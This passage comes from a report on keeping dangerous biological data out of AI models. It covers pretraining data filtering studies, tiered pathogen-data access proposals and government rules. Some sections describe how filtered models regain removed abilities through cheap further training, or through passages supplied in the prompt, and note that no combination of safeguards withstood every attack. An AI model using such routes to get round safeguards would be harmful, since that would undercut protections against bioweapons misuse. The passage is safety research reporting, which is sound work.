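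O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. One flaw of the test is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%, so they also used a harder version that doesn't show the model the answer options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

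The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. They had no hidden content for later training to bring back, unlike a model adjusted by approximate unlearning.

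Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might still help someone understand and combine many passages.

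The same property could help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model on filtered data, then give approved researchers a version connected to a restricted library. It could later recall a document by deleting it from the library, without retraining the model.

#### Anthropic's results

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered a model's score on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

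(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Two thirds remained. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, programming, prose or ordinary science.

Of the six ways the researchers tried to detect harmful documents, a large model with written instructions scored best on artificial examples. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The filter failed, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples. A developer therefore has to train a model to see whether a filter works, rather than rely on the filter's accuracy on test documents.

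Outsiders know little about how companies filter their data. OpenAI has said it removed hazardous biological material from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about the subject.

#### When the removed data is still available

The newest results show how much the effect of filtering depends on what happens to the data afterwards. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. These models learn patterns in proteins the way a language model learns patterns in text.

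Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected other tasks, and the gap grew with model size. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Further training on the removed data then restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. This excludes the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most of it is public. The researchers also measured general skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and trained each model only once. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right text.

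If computing is that cheap, the data is the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. In the protein study, removing only some groups of viruses from the data lowered performance mostly on those groups, so the models had learned little about them from the others. Restricting access to a narrow set of data could therefore have a real effect, at least for models of this size. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that some developers have cited filtering to justify publishing their weights. That justification is weak if the removed data is easy to download.

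#### Filter errors

Filters remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 1,000 is dangerous. A set of 400 million documents would then contain 400,000 dangerous ones, but a filter that drops 8.42% of the set would remove about 34 million. Even if the filter caught every dangerous document, almost 99% of what it removed would be harmless. If it caught only 95% of them, 20,000 would remain.

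Removing harmless documents does less harm than these numbers suggest, because models trained on the rest still do well on general tests. But those tests might miss a specific weakness, such as trouble explaining a rare infection to a doctor. One improvement is to remove less of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi, 2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful article can stay in the training data without its dangerous sentence.

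Missed documents are harder to deal with. O'Brien and colleagues' results show that an imperfect filter can still leave a model with little usable knowledge of the dangerous material. But their experiment can't rule out that a more capable model might learn more from the few documents that remain.

Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness from almost any text, but precise scientific facts from only a small number of documents.

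### Restricting access to new data

Since 2026, several proposals have aimed to control dangerous data before any developer can download it. The most detailed is *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they are likely to help an AI system learn dangerous abilities.

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, users would need to apply for access, and the provider would log what they download and limit bulk downloads. Level 2 would add identity checks, level 3 would add approval of each use, and level 4 would add screening in advance.

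Data at the top two levels would stay inside trusted research environments. Researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results may leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models they trained there.

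This would make recall practical. The provider could close access at once, would know who had used the data, and would have every affected model on its own computers. But it would be expensive, because training a large model takes far more computing power than most existing environments have.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. They base this partly on the US National Institutes of Health's system for controlling access to people's genetic data. Scientists have complained of months of waiting and unexplained refusals under that system. The rules would also cover private companies, which many American research rules don't.

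NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the models themselves. These would complement data controls, which achieve little if anyone can download a model already trained on the data.

#### Public duplicates and lost research

The obvious objection is that much of the data is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that others can train a filtered model on whatever remains online. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and limit their proposal to new data. They argue that producing biological data takes money and expertise, so more powerful future models will depend on datasets that don't exist yet. Yassif, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also favours controls on future datasets, but says nobody yet knows how broad the controls must be.

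The reply works only if models can't gain the same abilities from older or less sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict useful properties of viruses from genetic sequences alone, and say that their levels would need revising if this became common. The protein study found little sign of such generalisation, but its largest model had only 3 billion weights.

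A second objection is that restrictions would slow beneficial research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is sympathetic to the proposal but tests it against the events of January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine designers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in this case a panel would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

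Alternatively, the exception could make data on any newly detected human disease open by default and let a panel restrict it later. That would protect the early response, but it would mean publishing some data that nobody could recall afterwards.

Tiered access might even help some researchers. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a US bill that would give researchers a single entry point to biological data, especially data that the federal government funds or manages. The sponsor mainly wants the data to be used more widely, but a single entry point would also be a natural place to check users and log downloads. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) likewise presents managed access as a remedy for the scattering of American data across incompatible systems.

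#### Government rules

Recent American rules mostly concern experiments. A policy announced in summer 2026 covers federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes new safety rules for research with biohazards.

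There are also proposals for governing the data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes part of a chapter to biological data and an appendix to bills on biosecurity and AI. But the Pathogen Data Board is still a proposal, and Jassi Pannu, one of its proponents, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data to exclude. Each company that filters its data has to guess what to remove.

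### Which privacy practices would help

Several practices that help with personal data would also help the university laboratory, but others depend on features that a recall lacks.

| Practice | Use for dangerous data | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Show whom to contact, ideally in private | Useless for anonymous downloads or copies passed on |
| Licences | Can oblige companies and universities to delete on request | Won't deter someone planning harm |
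| Versioning | Tells holders that their copy is out of date | The differences may reveal what was dangerous, unless harmless entries go too |
| Lineage records | Show which models to test or withdraw first | Miss models that learned the ability elsewhere |
| Individual requests | None | Nobody has a personal record to ask about |
| Exception for disproportionate effort | Can't justify stopping early | The last few copies may be the ones that matter |

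In a recall, lineage records would instead help testers decide which models to check first. They could start with the models trained on the measurements, then test their fine-tuned and distilled descendants for the ability itself. Descendants that lack the ability could stay in use, but any model that has it would need attention, even one unrelated to the measurements.

The laboratory published the measurements for anonymous download. It can still take down its own copy, write privately to the sites and developers it knows about, and ask them to test their models. But it can't tell whether anyone else has the file, and the more widely it asks, the more people will learn that the file is worth keeping. If it had released the measurements through a trusted research environment instead, it could close access the same day and examine every model trained there.
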